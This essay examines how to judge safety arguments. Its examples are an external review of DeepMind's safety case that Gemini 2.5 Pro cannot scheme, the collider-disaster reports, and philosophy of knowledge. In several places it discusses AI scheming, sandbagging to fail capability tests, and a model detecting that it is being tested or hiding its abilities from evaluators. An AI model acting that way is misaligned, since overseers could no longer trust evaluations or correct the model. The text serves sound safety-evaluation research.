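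The standard doesn't demand certainty, because it allows residual doubts. Engineers might design a system to survive the failure of one sensor, because experience suggests that this is enough, while knowing that two could fail. They may accept this doubt if they can show that its risk is below some threshold, given how likely they are to be wrong and the worst that could follow. If the risk is above the threshold, they need to fix the problem. Small doubts can also add up. Bloomfield and Rushby say of one kind that "10 might be OK, but not 100", so the developer has to keep track of how many there are.

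### Can a real safety case meet this standard?

One objection is that nobody can list every defeater, since the most dangerous ones may be ones nobody has thought of. Some specialists also deny that arguments about complicated systems can be deductive. *CoDefeater* (2024) describes assurance arguments as typically inductive, meaning that the lower claims support the upper one without guaranteeing it. If these critics are right, every real safety case fails the test, including those for systems that have run safely for decades, so the test can't distinguish good cases from bad ones.

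Rushby proposes moving the uncertainty out of the reasoning and into the evidence. A developer can't prove that a list of hazards is complete, but can claim that it is and give evidence that the search was thorough. Rushby considers this a real change because a deductive argument makes the developer state the claim and defend it to reviewers, while an inductive argument would let the developer leave it unstated.

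Rushby also separates doubts that more work can reduce from those that make the evidence worthless. Testing covers only a sample of what a system might do. He calls this a graduated defeater, and developers can manage it by testing more. But if they tested different software from what they deployed, no amount of that testing will help. He calls this a noetic defeater, and developers have to eliminate it. In the example of the twelve testers, the small sample would be a graduated defeater and the two-hour limit a noetic one, at least for a claim about what people could do in two months.

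Critics also worry about the effort spent investigating objections that prove unfounded. Rushby replies that this work should get easier as a safety case matures, because the developer will already have recorded answers to most such objections.

This is a good defence for machines that engineers understand thoroughly. Evidence of a careful search is still inductive, so Rushby has only moved the doubt, though to where reviewers can see it and argue about it. The defence is much weaker for AI. Bloomfield and Rushby say justified confidence requires "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, and Rushby noted in 2020 that machine learning produces software with an opaque internal structure, which challenges the predictability that current assurance methods depend on.

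Nobody has near-complete understanding of a large language model, so a safety case for one would probably fail Assurance 2.0 even if the model were harmless. A regulator would therefore learn little from the word "unsound" alone, and more from a list of the remaining defeaters and how serious each one is.

### Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case on scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims that the developer did not intend. It concluded that the company's model Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, including Bloomfield, examined the argument using Assurance 2.0 in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026). A team of six spent about a day a week on the review for three months and had little contact with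 the company.

Google DeepMind's argument has two branches. According to the first, a misaligned model would need two abilities to cause severe harm: top human-level stealth, and at least basic situational awareness, which includes knowing facts about itself and its deployment and being able to use them. The second branch is that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these. If $H$ means that the model can cause severe harm, $S$ that it has the stealth and $A$ that it has the awareness, the argument is

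$$H \rightarrow (S \land A), \qquad \neg S \lor \neg A, \qquad \text{therefore } \neg H$$

This argument is valid, because if severe harm requires both abilities and one is missing, severe harm can't occur. Any fault must be in one of the two premises or in the support for them.

Barrett and colleagues criticised the "or" in the second branch because the guidance they followed discourages such arguments. They pointed out that a model with only one of the abilities might still cause severe harm. If so, the problem is in the first branch, where Google DeepMind claimed that harm requires both. Given that claim, showing that either ability is missing would be enough to rule out severe harm.

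### Does severe harm require exceptional stealth?

Google DeepMind supported the stealth requirement with an analogy to its employees. It argued that oversight has historically been enough to stop all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or taking over the company, so an AI under comparable oversight would need to be as stealthy as those people. The argument's diagram states this more bluntly: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". The evidence listed for this is "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting it.

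They offered two counterexamples. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows on 8.5 million machines, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On August 1, 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, people with access to an important system made a mistake that the ordinary controls didn't catch, and nobody had to conceal anything.

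Google DeepMind could reply that these were accidents and its analogy was about sabotage, which seems a fair reading. But the accidents show that ordinary controls can let a very harmful change through, and the analogy relied on those controls.

It is less clear that the losses were "severe harm", because Google DeepMind never defined the term in the safety case. In another paper it described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity", and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which was more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Knight Capital lost less than $500 million, so only CrowdStrike is a counterexample by the reviewers' definition, and perhaps neither is by Google DeepMind's description.

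The safety case also left other important terms undefined. It did not say precisely what counted as top human-level stealth or basic situational awareness. It also did not make clear whether "the AI model" included the tools and software around it, or whether "internal deployment" meant Google DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Without these definitions, test results and counterexamples can do little to confirm or refute the claims.

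### What kinds of defeater did the reviewers find?

The evidence for the second branch came from tests. Barrett and colleagues judged it by asking whether the results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not reliably show the two abilities on these tests, but weak support for the broader claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in real use. A model with those abilities might still do badly because the tests were too narrow or because it was deliberately underperforming (sandbagging).

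The review lists 20 defeaters, half of which Google DeepMind had already noted. Barrett and colleagues labelled few of their findings by kind, but the main ones can be sorted by what they attack.

| Finding | What it attacks | Kind of defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The CrowdStrike outage happened despite ordinary oversight | The claim that humans under such oversight cannot cause severe harm | Rebutting, if the outage was severe enough |
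| The promised threat modelling and examples are missing | The evidence for that claim | Undermining |
| AI can work faster than employees and produce more than people can review | The step from employees to AI | Undercutting |
| The cited experts do not agree on how much situational awareness severe harm requires | The evidence of "expert consensus" | Undermining |
| There were few human results to compare the model with, and they were noisy | The evidence that the model was less stealthy than people | Undermining |
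| Nine of the 11 situational awareness tests measured essentially the same thing | The step from failing the tests to lacking the ability | Undercutting |
| The model may have been sandbagging | The step from failing the tests to lacking the ability | Undercutting |
| Two of the five stealth tests pointed weakly the other way | The claim that the model lacks top human-level stealth | Rebutting, but weak |
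| The argument covers scheming, while the top claim covers all severe harm by a misaligned model | The step to the top claim | Undercutting |

The two rebutting defeaters in the table attack claims lower down in the argument, so if either is correct, the top claim becomes unsupported rather than false. If humans under ordinary oversight can cause severe harm, Google DeepMind loses its main reason for thinking that an AI would need exceptional stealth, but an AI might still need it. If Gemini 2.5 Pro did have exceptional stealth, it might still have lacked situational awareness. The evidence that it had such stealth is very thin, since the reviewers considered those two tests poor measures of it.

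The wording of the top claim makes it easier to rebut than it needed to be. In the diagram, Google DeepMind claimed that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". One credible route to severe harm would rebut this, and the reviewers described some that require neither ability, such as harm that begins with an employee's mistake. These routes don't contradict the claim in the paper's abstract, which is only that the model was "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. Barrett and colleagues recommended narrowing the top claim or adding arguments to cover the other routes.

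### What the reviewers concluded about the model

Barrett and colleagues found "important gaps and shortcomings" in the safety case. They judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, although they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one. They said the gaps reflected the state of the whole field.

They wrote three "counter-cases" arguing that Google DeepMind had relied too heavily on its tests, on human oversight, and on evaluating the model without also evaluating the organisation around it. They meant to show only that the safety case did not yet justify a conclusion as strong as the one Google DeepMind had stated. They did not conclude that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and they stated that the counter-cases "do not attempt to show that severe harm will occur".

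The reviewers did not conclude that the model was safe either. They did not assess confidence in the top claim because Assurance 2.0 puts the test of soundness first, and the argument had not passed it. Google DeepMind had noted some defeaters and called them important, but it expected its case to hold in the near future. The reviewers took this to mean that Google DeepMind had accepted the defeaters as residual risks, but it had not estimated those risks or explained why they were acceptable.

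This restraint is logically correct, but METR's reviews are more useful to someone deciding about deployment because they include an opinion on the risk. Someone who read only Barrett and colleagues' review would know that Google DeepMind had not shown the model to be safe, but not how likely it was to cause harm.

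## How much risk remains if the argument may be wrong?

A regulator deciding about a model needs an estimate of the risk. Even if nobody has found a flaw in the safety argument, it may contain a mistake, so the figure it arrives at is not quite the risk. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains how to allow for this. Its main example is a series of arguments, beginning in 1999, that particle colliders would not destroy the Earth. Critics found several gaps in those arguments, but the conclusion never changed.

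### Adding the chance of a flaw

Let $q$ be the chance that the argument is unsound, $r_s$ the risk of catastrophe if it is sound, and $r_u$ the risk if it is not. The argument must be one or the other, so the overall risk $r$ is the sum of two parts:

$$r = (1-q)\,r_s + q\,r_u$$

The total risk is the sum of two parts. The first is the risk if the argument is sound, $r_s$, times the chance that it is sound. The second is the risk if it is unsound, times the chance that it is unsound. A safety document gives only $r_s$, because the calculation assumes that the document's reasoning is right.

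Suppose a developer puts the risk at one in a million. A reviewer thinks there is a 10% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would then be one in a thousand. The total is

$$0.9 \times 10^{-6} + 0.1 \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-4}$$

or about one in ten thousand, a hundred times the developer's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second part, so a more impressive figure from the developer would make no difference. If the developer had said one in a trillion, the total would still be one in ten thousand. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$ that a collider would cause a black-hole disaster. The chance of a mistake somewhere in the physics is far larger than that.

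The correction matters much less when the stated risk is high. Ord and colleagues point out that it might change 10% to 10.001%, a difference nobody would care about. The correction usually raises very low estimates, because almost any other figure is higher.

Nobody knows the two new numbers precisely. Ord and colleagues base their estimate of the chance of a flaw on retractions of biomedical papers. One statistical model suggested that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be retracted if all journals got as much scrutiny as the top ones. Serious flaws are presumably more common than retractions, since many never lead to one. The flaw may be in the theory, the model built from it, or the calculations. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

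The risk if the argument is unsound is harder to estimate, and it depends on what counts as a flaw. If a misplaced decimal point counts, flaws are common but most leave the danger unchanged, whereas serious errors are rarer and each one matters more. A reviewer can use either definition, but has to use the same one when estimating the chance that the argument is flawed and the risk if it is.

*Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) calculates probabilities only for arguments already judged sound, whereas this formula also covers arguments that might be unsound.

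### What changes when someone finds a flaw

Once a reviewer is certain that the argument is unsound, the risk estimate is $r_u$. How much this changes the estimate depends on what the reviewer believed before. In each row below, the risk would be one in a million if the argument were sound.

| Chance of a flaw beforehand | Risk if the argument is unsound | Estimate before the discovery | Estimate after it | Increase |
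|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 500 times |
| 10% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times |
| 90% | 1 in 1,000 | 9 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 2 in a million | 1.1 in a million | 2 in a million | 1.8 times |

Finding a flaw in the argument can multiply the estimated risk by at most one divided by the probability previously given to a flaw. The estimate can therefore rise at most tenfold for someone who allowed a 10% chance of a flaw, but it may rise much more for someone who thought a flaw almost impossible.

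The last row resembles METR's position in May 2026, when its outside evidence made the risk look very low whether or not Anthropic's argument worked. One of the first two rows better describes the position of a reader who had only Anthropic's report.

A flaw in one step also makes flaws in other steps more likely, because they may share a cause. Suppose half of all safety teams are careful and get 1% of their steps wrong, and the other half are careless and get 20% wrong. A reviewer checks one step of a ten-step argument and finds an error. The chance that the team is careless rises from 50% to 95%, and the chance of at least one more error in the other nine steps rises from 48% to 83%. Repairing the first error doesn't fix any others, so a reviewer who finds one should check the remaining steps more closely.

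### The collider reports of 1999

In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei at very high energy. The most serious worry was about "strangelets", hypothetical lumps of matter containing many strange quarks. A stable strangelet with negative charge might attract ordinary nuclei, absorb them and grow until it had consumed the planet.

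The laboratory's director asked four physicists to review this and other disaster scenarios. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues made two kinds of argument. The first was theoretical. A disaster could happen only if strange matter was stable in bulk, small lumps of it (strangelets) lasted long enough, these lumps were negatively charged, and the collider produced them. The physicists thought each of these unlikely, especially the last, because strangelets are cold and the collisions are extremely hot.

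The second argument came from astronomy. Cosmic rays, which include heavy nuclei, have struck the Moon for about five billion years. By the physicists' estimate, the Moon has survived some $2 \times 10^{22}$ collisions between iron nuclei at energies like RHIC's, about a hundred billion times as many as were planned at RHIC over ten years.

But RHIC's two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might come out almost at rest. When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus on the Moon, the products fly on at nearly the speed of light, and a strangelet might break up before it could do any harm. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, pointed out this "potential loophole". If collisions produced strangelets only at the slow speeds possible in RHIC, the Moon's survival would be no evidence about the danger.

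Dar and colleagues proposed a different astronomical argument. Cosmic rays occasionally collide nearly head-on in space, and these collisions could produce slow strangelets. The strangelets would drift into the gas that forms stars and eventually destroy some of those stars in explosions resembling supernovae. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy per thousand years, so dangerous strangelets must be very rare. Dar and colleagues derived a limit of about two in a hundred million on the probability of a disaster during RHIC's planned ten years of operation, and called this kind of limit "fool-proof".

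The argument from stars also had a gap. If strangelets decayed after, say, a second, those made in space would vanish long before reaching a star, but one made at RHIC would have time to reach the surrounding matter. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged this in a revised version of their report and conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk. Kent's *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000) listed further gaps. For example, the best lunar limits depended on iron nuclei being a good substitute for gold.

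Jaffe and colleagues replied that these objections relied on contrived physics and, even if valid, would not make dangerous strangelets any more likely. They were right that the objections undercut only the astronomical arguments, and Kent agreed that the theoretical arguments were unaffected.

### Kent's criticism of the risk bounds

Even without these gaps, the limits were less reassuring than they looked. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) multiplied them by the world's population, then about six billion. A two in a hundred million risk of killing everyone means 120 expected deaths. Kent thought no government would have approved RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 people, so the limit alone could not justify running it. De Rújula, who led a CERN panel on the question, reportedly called this multiplication "absurd".

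The limit was an upper bound and not an estimate, as Kent stressed, and the true risk could well be zero. But Kent's test seems fair, because anyone who relies on a bound alone has to be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is as high as the bound allows.

The physicists also made more obvious mistakes. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC would be safe to run for 500 million years, but at their own upper limit on the risk, two in a billion per year, one disaster would be expected in that time. The first version of the Brookhaven report described a bound of about one in ten thousand as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent's criticisms, Jaffe and colleagues removed such phrases, declined to say what level of risk was acceptable, and emphasised that they relied on the theoretical arguments.

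The conclusion had not changed, but the public argument for it had. Kent believed the US government had authorised the experiments partly on the basis of the original version. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

Kent's paper also contained an error, mistakenly doubling one of the Brookhaven bounds, which Kent corrected in a 2015 note. Kent pointed out in the note that if the risk had been exactly at the stated lunar bounds, the Moon would still have had about a 37% chance of surviving. By the 5% standard used earlier for the twelve testers, those bounds should have been three times as high.

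Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out another gap in 2005, after RHIC had been running for five years. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. According to Ord and colleagues, Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this using the rate at which planets form, and calculated that the risk was less than one in a trillion per year, which was a stronger claim than the flawed argument had supported.

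### Black holes and white dwarfs

For the next machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) at CERN, the main worry was microscopic black holes. Physicists had generally assumed that these would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation. Critics asked what would happen if that theory, which some physicists hoped to test at the LHC, was wrong.

Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, answered with three arguments, each covering the failure of the one before:

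1. Several physical theories imply that the black holes would decay rapidly.
2. If they did not decay, they would probably keep an electric charge. Cosmic rays would then have made similar ones that stopped inside the Earth, and these have done no harm.
3. If they were both stable and uncharged, they would either grow too slowly to matter during the Earth's natural lifetime, or have destroyed white dwarfs (the dense remnants of stars) that astronomers can still see.

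They concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever". The third argument was the important addition because it still worked even if the usual theory of black holes was wrong.

Ord and colleagues praised this structure but did not think it was enough. If only one in 10,000 arguments this good has a serious flaw, and society will accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, then the risk of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. Nobody had argued for a figure that low. But such a figure may be easier to defend than they suggest. For instance, a mistake about white dwarfs would not make the black holes stable, or even enable the LHC to produce them.

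No court has settled the matter. In *The Black Hole Case*, Johnson (2009) reported that jurisdictional obstacles had kept every lawsuit against the LHC from reaching a ruling on the merits.

### What should a reviewer in 1999 have said?

A reviewer of the first Brookhaven report could reasonably have agreed that RHIC was very unlikely to destroy the Earth. The theoretical arguments were good, and nobody has since refuted them. But the reviewer should also have said that the Moon's survival was weak evidence about slow strangelets, that the supernova argument depended on strangelets being long-lived, and that a bound of one in ten thousand was far too high to be reassuring. A reviewer could have worked all of this out in 1999. It would be harsher to blame a reviewer for missing the point that Tegmark and Bostrom made six years later.

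The practical advice would have been to correct the report before anyone relied on it, and to tell the government that the case depended on theory. Officials could then have asked the most important question, which was how confident physicists were in the theory. Kent thought that more theoretical work, perhaps combined with cautious early experiments, could almost certainly have tightened the bounds. A delay of some months would have been minor compared with what was at stake, although a reviewer who trusted the theory would not have expected to learn much from it.

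### Two arguments for the same claim

The theoretical and astronomical arguments that RHIC is safe form what safety engineers call a two-legged argument. Each leg supports the conclusion separately, so if one fails, the other can still support it. In a chain of claims that must all hold, every extra claim adds another way to fail. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* suggests that several diverse sub-arguments might help where high confidence in such a chain is hard to reach.

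If the legs fail independently, the combined doubt is the product of their individual doubts, so two legs that each leave 10% doubt would together leave 1%. But legs often share assumptions. Kent warned that anyone combining the two arguments for RHIC would have to be careful, because the astronomical bounds also relied on theory.

Suppose there was one chance in a thousand that the theoretical arguments were wrong. If the astronomical limit of two in a hundred million still held in that case, the overall risk would be at most two in a hundred billion, or 0.12 expected deaths. Now suppose that whatever was wrong with the theory had a 1% chance of invalidating the astronomical limit too, in which case the risk would be one in a thousand. The possibility that both fail adds one in a hundred million to the overall risk, or 60 expected deaths, which is almost all of the remaining risk.

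*The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) studied this problem for software, using a two-legged argument that a system would fail less than once in a thousand uses. One leg was a long series of tests without a failure, which is good evidence only if the procedure for deciding whether each output is correct (the "oracle") works. The other was a formal verification that the software matched its specification, which is good evidence only if the specification is right. The two doubts are linked, since people who misunderstand what the system should do may get both the specification and the oracle wrong.

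In one example, each leg of the argument alone left a doubt of 0.12, and the two together left 0.045. The second leg reduced the doubt considerably, but multiplying the two doubts would have given 0.014, which is much too optimistic.

They also found an example in which a second favourable leg made things worse:

| Evidence | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|
| Neither leg | 80.01% |
| Verification only | 96.59% |
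| 10,006 tests without a failure only | 99.96% |
| Both | 96.71% |

Passing verification raises confidence when it is the only evidence, but adding it to the tests makes the doubt almost ninety times larger. Littlewood and Wright assumed that any system would pass verification against a wrong specification. Against a correct one, fewer than one system in a hundred would pass in this example, because perfect software was so rare. A pass was therefore a reason to suspect the specification, and the chance that it was wrong rose from 0.04% with the tests alone to 3.7% with tests and verification together. If the specification was wrong, the oracle probably was too, in which case the 10,006 clean tests provided very little evidence.

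Littlewood and Wright thought that some of the numbers in this example were unrealistic, and they did not claim that real experts' beliefs would produce the effect. The mechanism is plausible, though. An AI model that behaves perfectly in thousands of safety tests may be well behaved, or it may be able to detect that it is being tested. If even a well-behaved model would normally fail a few of the tests, a perfect record is a reason to doubt them.

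### When a reviewer's own evidence is the second leg

When a reviewer accepts the conclusion on outside evidence, that evidence is the second leg, alongside the developer's argument. Coming from another organisation does not make it independent. Both legs should tend to agree if the system is safe, but their mistakes should have different causes. The reviewer's evidence has to remain reliable even if the developer's argument is wrong.

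Suppose the developer's and reviewer's legs of the argument each have a 10% chance of a serious flaw, and the risk is one in a thousand if both are flawed. If the flaws are independent, both legs are flawed 1% of the time, which contributes one in a hundred thousand to the risk. If the reviewer's leg is flawed half the time when the developer's is, the contribution is five times larger, or one in twenty thousand. That is only half the one in ten thousand that a single leg would have left.

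METR's outside evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 was partly independent of Anthropic's. The survey's badly chosen answer options could not have affected what the public saw the model do. But METR's time-horizon tests measured software tasks, so, like Anthropic's evidence, they were weak evidence about whether another field might be easier to automate. Public use was better evidence about other fields. If the model had been hiding its abilities, it might have done so in Anthropic's tests, in METR's and in public, which would have made all of the evidence misleading. Information that METR got from Anthropic could also have repeated Anthropic's mistakes.

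A reviewer can list the ways the developer's argument might fail and check whether the outside evidence would still hold in each case.

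## Is a good argument worth anything if the conclusion is true anyway?

A reviewer who has strong evidence of their own for a conclusion may wonder why it matters that the developer argued badly for it. Philosophers since Plato have discussed the more general question of whether knowing something is any better than believing it and happening to be right.

### The road to Larissa

In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates compares two people who might lead a traveller to the city of Larissa. One knows the way, and the other has never been there but has a correct opinion about which road to take. Socrates says the second will be "just as good a guide" (Lamb's 1924 translation).

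Meno objects that someone who knows will always find the right way, while someone with a correct opinion will find it only sometimes. Socrates replies that a person can't go wrong as long as their opinion stays correct. Meno accepts this and wonders why anyone values knowledge more than correct opinion. But he may have agreed too soon, because he seems to have been thinking about many journeys and Socrates about one.

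Socrates thinks knowledge is better than correct opinion, because an opinion is easily lost until its owner works out why it is true. He compares correct opinions to the statues of the legendary sculptor Daedalus, which supposedly ran away unless someone tied them down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Value of Knowledge* gives the example of a road to Larissa that at first seems to lead the wrong way. A traveller with only a correct opinion might turn back, while one who knew the road would carry on.

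A developer could abandon a correct safety conclusion in the same way. If a harmless model gets an alarming but misleading test result, a developer who understands why the model is harmless can probably explain the result, but one who doesn't may withdraw the model unnecessarily.

But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Value* points out that a stubborn person can hold a correct opinion more firmly than someone who knows it is true, because people with good reasons for their beliefs tend to change their minds when the evidence changes. Firmness therefore can't be the whole difference between knowledge and correct opinion, and it could be dangerous in a developer.

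### The swamping problem

The modern debate mostly concerns reliabilism, the theory that knowledge is roughly true belief from a reliable process, meaning one that usually produces true beliefs. Pritchard (2016), in *Veritism and Epistemic Value*, sets out the main objection to it, which philosophers call the swamping problem:

1. If a property is valuable only as a means to some further good, it adds no value to a thing that already has that good.
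2. Coming from a reliable process is valuable in a belief only as a means to truth.
3. So a true belief from a reliable process is no more valuable than any other true belief.
4. Knowledge is true belief from a reliable process.
5. So knowledge is no more valuable than mere true belief.

Zagzebski gives the best-known illustration in *The Search for the Source of Epistemic Good*. If an espresso tastes good, it makes no difference whether the machine that made it is reliable. Jonathan Kvanvig similarly argued that a beautiful work of art is no better for also being likely to be beautiful. In *The Swamping Problem Redux*, he says that adding one good thing to another doesn't always make the whole better.

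The argument also applies to qualities other than reliability. If people want good evidence and valid reasoning only because they lead to true conclusions, then a good safety argument adds nothing to a conclusion that is already true.

The weakest premise is probably the general one about means. Goldman and Olsson (2009), in *Reliabilism and the Value of Knowledge*, compare having $1,000 with having $1,000 and a lottery ticket that has a 10% chance of winning another $1,000. The ticket is valuable only because money is, but it still makes its owner better off. By contrast, a bank certificate for a lump of gold adds nothing to the value of the gold, because its value comes from gold the owner already has. A means can therefore add value if it may bring more of the good than is already there.

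J. Adam Carter and Benjamin Jarvis raised another doubt, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia. If reliability adds no value to a true belief because the belief is already true, it should also add none to a false belief, because that belief is already false. Every belief is true or false, so features such as justification would never make a belief more valuable, which is hard to accept.

A simpler reply is that the swamping argument applies only once the truth is known, and reviewers of AI risk never know it for certain. Suppose a reviewer is 99% sure from outside evidence that a model is safe. The developer then produces an independent argument that is ten times as likely to be available if the model is safe as if it isn't. The odds that the model is safe rise from 99:1 to 990:1, so the doubt falls from 1% to about 0.1%, which is a big improvement if the danger is a catastrophe. If the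 reviewer's doubt had been one in a trillion, the same argument would have made no practical difference.

Pritchard himself answers that the swamping argument concerns only intellectual value. Knowledge could still have more practical value, which is presumably what a regulator cares about.

### Having good reasons and believing for those reasons

The philosopher John Turri describes two jurors, Miss Knowit and Miss Not, who follow the same trial closely and have the same good evidence that the defendant is guilty. Both conclude that he is, but only Miss Knowit believes it because of the evidence. Miss Not might believe it just because she dislikes his face.

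Philosophers say that both jurors have *propositional* justification, because their evidence supports the proposition that the defendant is guilty. Only Miss Knowit also has *doxastic* justification, because only her belief is based on that evidence.

The distinction helps describe METR's disagreement with Anthropic about Claude Opus 4.6. By May 2026, the public's experience with the model had given both organizations good reasons for the conclusion, but Anthropic had already reached it in February, mainly from its staff survey. METR's evidence therefore justified the conclusion without justifying Anthropic's earlier belief in it. If only METR had had that evidence, Anthropic would have lacked those reasons even in May.

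But a published argument may not give the real reasons for a company's belief. Anthropic's staff may have been sure about the model from working with it every day, and cited the survey because it was easier to write up. Their belief would then be better justified than their report suggests. The reverse can happen if a company decides to release a model for commercial reasons and someone writes a good safety argument afterwards. A reviewer can test whether the decision depended on the survey by asking what survey result, if any, would have changed it.

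Turri argues that basing a belief on good evidence isn't enough to justify it. For example, someone might see smoke and fire engines and conclude that there is a fire, but only because they read in tea leaves that smoke and fire engines mean fire. Demircioglu (2019) replies in *The priority of propositional justification* that Turri's counterexamples are far from decisive. Whoever is right, a developer can have excellent test data and draw the right conclusion from it by a bad inference. The developer then needs to correct its reasoning, and more tests would be a waste of time.

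Given the same evidence, a belief is no more likely to be true because it rests on that evidence. Bondy and Pritchard (2018), in *Propositional epistemic luck, epistemic risk, and epistemic justification*, accept this but think that whether a belief rests on the evidence still matters, for reasons to do with luck and risk. Miss Not, for example, would have voted to convict even if all the evidence had pointed to someone else.

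### Right by luck, for good reasons

In 1963, Edmund Gettier showed that someone can believe something true for good reasons and still apparently not know it. In one of his cases, as the Internet Encyclopedia retells it, your boss tells you that your colleague Jones will get a job you wanted, and you see Jones put ten coins in his pocket. You conclude that the person who gets the job has at least ten coins in their pocket. But your boss was teasing. You get the job, and you also happen to have ten coins in your pocket.

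Your conclusion is true and follows from what you had good reason to believe, but you were lucky, much as Alice was when she read the right time from a stopped clock.

A safety argument can reach a true conclusion by luck. Suppose a developer thoroughly tests a filter, finds that it blocks every request for a dangerous procedure, and concludes that users can't get the procedure from its product. A technician has left the filter switched off by mistake, but the model never learned the procedure, so users can't get it anyway. A reviewer who read only the document would find nothing wrong with it. Someone would have to inspect the product to discover that the filter was off.

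A few philosophers, such as Mark Kaplan, doubt that this kind of luck matters. If we reach the truth in a rationally defensible way, falling short of knowledge may not matter. That seems acceptable for the coins, since nothing depends on them, but less so for the filter, because the developer is presumably relying on it to block other things that the model did learn.

### Sosa's archer

Ernest Sosa compares forming a belief to shooting an arrow. A shot is accurate if it hits the target and adroit if it shows skill. It can be accurate *because* it is adroit, but it can also be both without the skill explaining the hit. In the Internet Encyclopedia's example, an archer shoots well, a trickster moves the target while the arrow is in the air, and a gust of wind carries the arrow to the new position.

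Each kind of shot corresponds to a kind of safety argument. The examples below use the filter and the earlier claim that fewer than one in a thousand amateurs could get dangerous help from a model.

| The shot | Accurate | Adroit | Accurate because adroit | A similar safety argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The archer aims badly, sneezes and hits | Yes | No | No | Twelve testers fail, and the true rate is below one in a thousand |
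| The archer aims well, but the wind blows the arrow off course | No | Yes | No | 3,000 testers fail, but the true rate is one in 500 |
| The archer aims well, and the wind carries the arrow to the moved target | Yes | Yes | No | The filter passes every test but is off in use, and the model never learned the procedure |
| The archer aims well and hits | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3,000 testers fail, and the true rate is below one in a thousand |

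METR's grades for agreement and analytical rigour correspond roughly to accuracy and adroitness, although the agreement grade reflects only METR's judgement of whether the conclusion is accurate. METR has no grade for whether the conclusion is right because of the argument. A bad argument is obviously not the reason the conclusion is right. When the argument is good, a reviewer has to find out what keeps the risk low and check that the argument depends on it.

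Sosa and others think knowledge is better than lucky true belief because the person who knows deserves credit for being right. Wayne Riggs compares Maude, who won an Olympic gold medal, with Martin, who found one in the woods. Zagzebski likes the idea of credit but points out that an espresso tastes no better if the machine gets credit for making it. She thinks credit adds value only if we treat a belief as something a person does, which a good motive can improve, rather than as a product. Goldman and Olsson object that someone in a Gettier case performs exactly as well as someone who knows, so credit can't explain the difference between them.

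Credit also makes no difference to the public, who are equally safe whether the developer was skilful or lucky. It matters more to a regulator deciding how far to trust that developer again.

### Goldman and Olsson's reply

Goldman and Olsson's main reply to the swamping problem is that a reliable method makes further true beliefs more likely. Suppose you are driving to Larissa and your navigation system is right at the first of two forks. If the system is reliable, it will probably be right at the second fork too, but if it was only lucky, you may well get lost.

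Let $F$ mean that a person will form more true beliefs of a similar kind, $K$ that the person knows something now, and $B$ that the person merely believes it truly. Their claim is

$$P(F \mid K) > P(F \mid B)$$

Suppose a reliable system is right 95% of the time and an unreliable one 50%. If both answer correctly at the first fork, the reliable system still has a 95% chance of being right at the second, and the unreliable one still has a 50% chance.

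The correct answer is weak evidence of which system you have. If you thought both systems were equally likely at first, one correct answer raises the chance that yours is reliable to only about 66%. You would learn much more by examining how the system works.

This is close to Meno's objection that the person who knows will always find the way. But it depends on four conditions, and Goldman and Olsson claim only that these normally hold.

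**Similar problems usually recur**, except for someone who is about to die or who faces a question that comes up only once. Safety questions seldom come up only once. The danger from the Brookhaven collider may have looked like a unique problem in 1999, but physicists faced a similar one a few years later with the Large Hadron Collider.

A good argument provides a method that people can use again. A navigation system can break or be stolen, and an assessment that depends on one expert's judgment may be impossible to repeat after that person leaves. The collider physicists, by contrast, could reuse their argument from cosmic rays.

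People tend to reuse a method that has caused no trouble, even if the method is bad. Olsson's *In Defense of the Conditional Probability Solution to the Swamping Problem* (2009) notes that a false belief often leads to a surprise, such as a dead end, which makes people less likely to use the same method again. But someone who wrongly believes that a catastrophe is very unlikely may get no such surprise for decades.

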